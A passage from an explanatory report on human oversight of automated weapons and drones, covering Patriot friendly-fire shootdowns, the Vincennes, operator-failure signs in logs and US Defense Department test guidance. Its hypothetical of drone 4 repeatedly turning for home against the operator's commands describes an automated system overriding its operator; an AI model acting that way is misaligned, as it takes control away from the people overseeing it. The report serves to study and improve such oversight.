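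Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before firing. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), this safeguard contributed to the second shootdown. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a launcher fires as soon as it is ready unless somebody stops it. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

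The official version, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), is different. Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. Central Command may have counted the "ready" order as a launch order, but the two accounts still disagree about what the radar was tracking.

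The Tornado case shows that asking a crew for permission adds little protection when the crew sees the software's conclusion and has almost nothing to check it against. The case doesn't show that a better display would have saved the aircraft, but according to the British inquiry, a working transponder alone would have.

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the officer lacked mode awareness, and a label reading "Ready: will fire at once" might have helped. Central Command's account suggests a different remedy, showing whether several reports come from independent evidence. Either remedy might still have failed, because people at three posts already believed that a missile was coming.

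The crews' error rate also can't be calculated from the shootdowns. Two of the 11 US engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but nobody has published how many false tracks the crews correctly rejected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. A realistic test of such a system must therefore include long periods in which almost everything on the screen is friendly.

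### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley reported that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. They protect friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can give permission.

Other changes improved what crews could see. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed battalion-level satellite radio and software that better identified aircraft and missiles. British commanders called for a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control.

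Crews began to practise situations like those of 2003 and learned to question the software's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army hadn't made the training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Similar friendly-fire incidents kept occurring in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script, so a test that follows its script closely could miss the problem.

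Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if somebody is sitting at the controls.

### The Vincennes, where people decided

The crew of the USS Vincennes made almost the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain gave the order to fire after crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing steadily.

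Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended displaying the most important data so that the captain and senior staff wouldn't have to look back and forth between screens. This is another reason to put the picture and any contrary evidence inside drone 2's request.

The case doesn't show that the ship's system should have decided by itself. Correct altitude data isn't a judgement about whether to attack, and nobody knows what an automatic system would have done with the other information it received. More trust in the ship's data might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews trusted their system too much. Training should therefore teach crews which information is reliable and how to check the rest.

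People still misidentify aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg destroyed one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, without killing anyone, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

### Signs of failure in the logs

Five common failures leave traces that somebody can look for before there is an accident.

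| Failure | Sign in the log | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by habit | Answers take three or four seconds, however hard the request | Remove trivial requests; ask for the operator's own judgment before showing the software's |
| Ignored alerts | The operator closes alerts unopened, or responds more slowly as the shift goes on | Improve the detector; stop interrupting with alerts that rarely need action |
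| Surprise at the system's actions | The operator reverses an action within seconds, or repeatedly sends commands that oppose it | Show the next step in advance; highlight automatic changes until the operator has seen them |
| Requests arriving too late | Requests expire unopened, or arrive with less time left than the operator usually needs | Ask earlier, or settle the question before takeoff |
| Operators switching a function off | Several operators disable the same function, or one leaves it off for most of a shift | Find out why and fix the cause |

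Opposing commands from the operator and the system can be an especially serious sign of failure. Olson describes a 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the copilot of an Airbus accidentally switched on a mode for abandoning the landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots tried to land, and they couldn't work out what it was doing. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. If an operator keeps sending drone 4 back to its search area and it keeps turning for home, the ground station should explain the conflict as well as record it.

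None of these signs is proof. A fast answer may come from an expert looking at an easy picture, so a supervisor who suspects habit should check with planted errors in the simulator. Opening a picture also doesn't prove that the operator understood it. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

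Operators may be right to switch a function off. If drone 2's launcher alerts are nearly always false, turning them off may free the operator to find the real launcher. Locking the alerts on would leave the operator with the false alarms, and the log would no longer show the switch-offs that are a sign of the problem.

When wording remedies, a designer can start from the general requirements in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), which are drawn from research on automation. For example, a system should direct the operator's attention to trends that matter and make clear when its performance has degraded. The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role before adapting these requirements, because a designer may not know what makes the job hard. It also notes that developers rarely use such research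 when designing operational systems.

### What official test guidance requires

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main US rules for testing these systems in realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how easy the interface is to use, how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The evaluation must cover what happens when the system leaves the conditions in which it normally performs well. Blanking the display and planting errors would be good ways to meet these requirements.

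The manual also requires test data that the developers haven't seen and that accounts for possible erroneous inputs, but this data is for testing the AI model. The manual doesn't require testers to give the operator deliberately wrong requests, and it doesn't set a sample size or pass mark for the operator's answers. A programme could therefore report that users found the system understandable without measuring how many false launchers they approved. The manual also defines "workload" as how much work the *system* can handle, although another passage calls for measuring operators' mental and physical state.

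The manual also does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, so if a language model writes drone 2's status line, the buyer will have to specify how to test it.

For earlier stages of testing, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends causing failures, such as slow networks and invalid inputs, and checking that error messages, logs and recovery work. It also recommends recording the data behind a system's decisions, so that testers can tell whether drone 2 had a poor picture or misread a good one. The guidebook describes the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

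It leaves out decision aids that don't physically act, so it might not cover software on the ground that ranks farmyard pictures, even though that software influences which farm the operator looks at. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers AI more broadly and calls for testing whether people's trust in a system matches its performance.

Testing in practice may lag behind this guidance. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on how well the technology performs rather than on how it works with its operators.

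A contract can fill the gap by naming the test and its pass marks. For the valley, it might require at least 25 trained operators to face a total of 300 planted errors between them, with separate limits on approving wrong reports, refusing right ones and letting requests expire. The buyer should set those limits before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that the operators did well enough.
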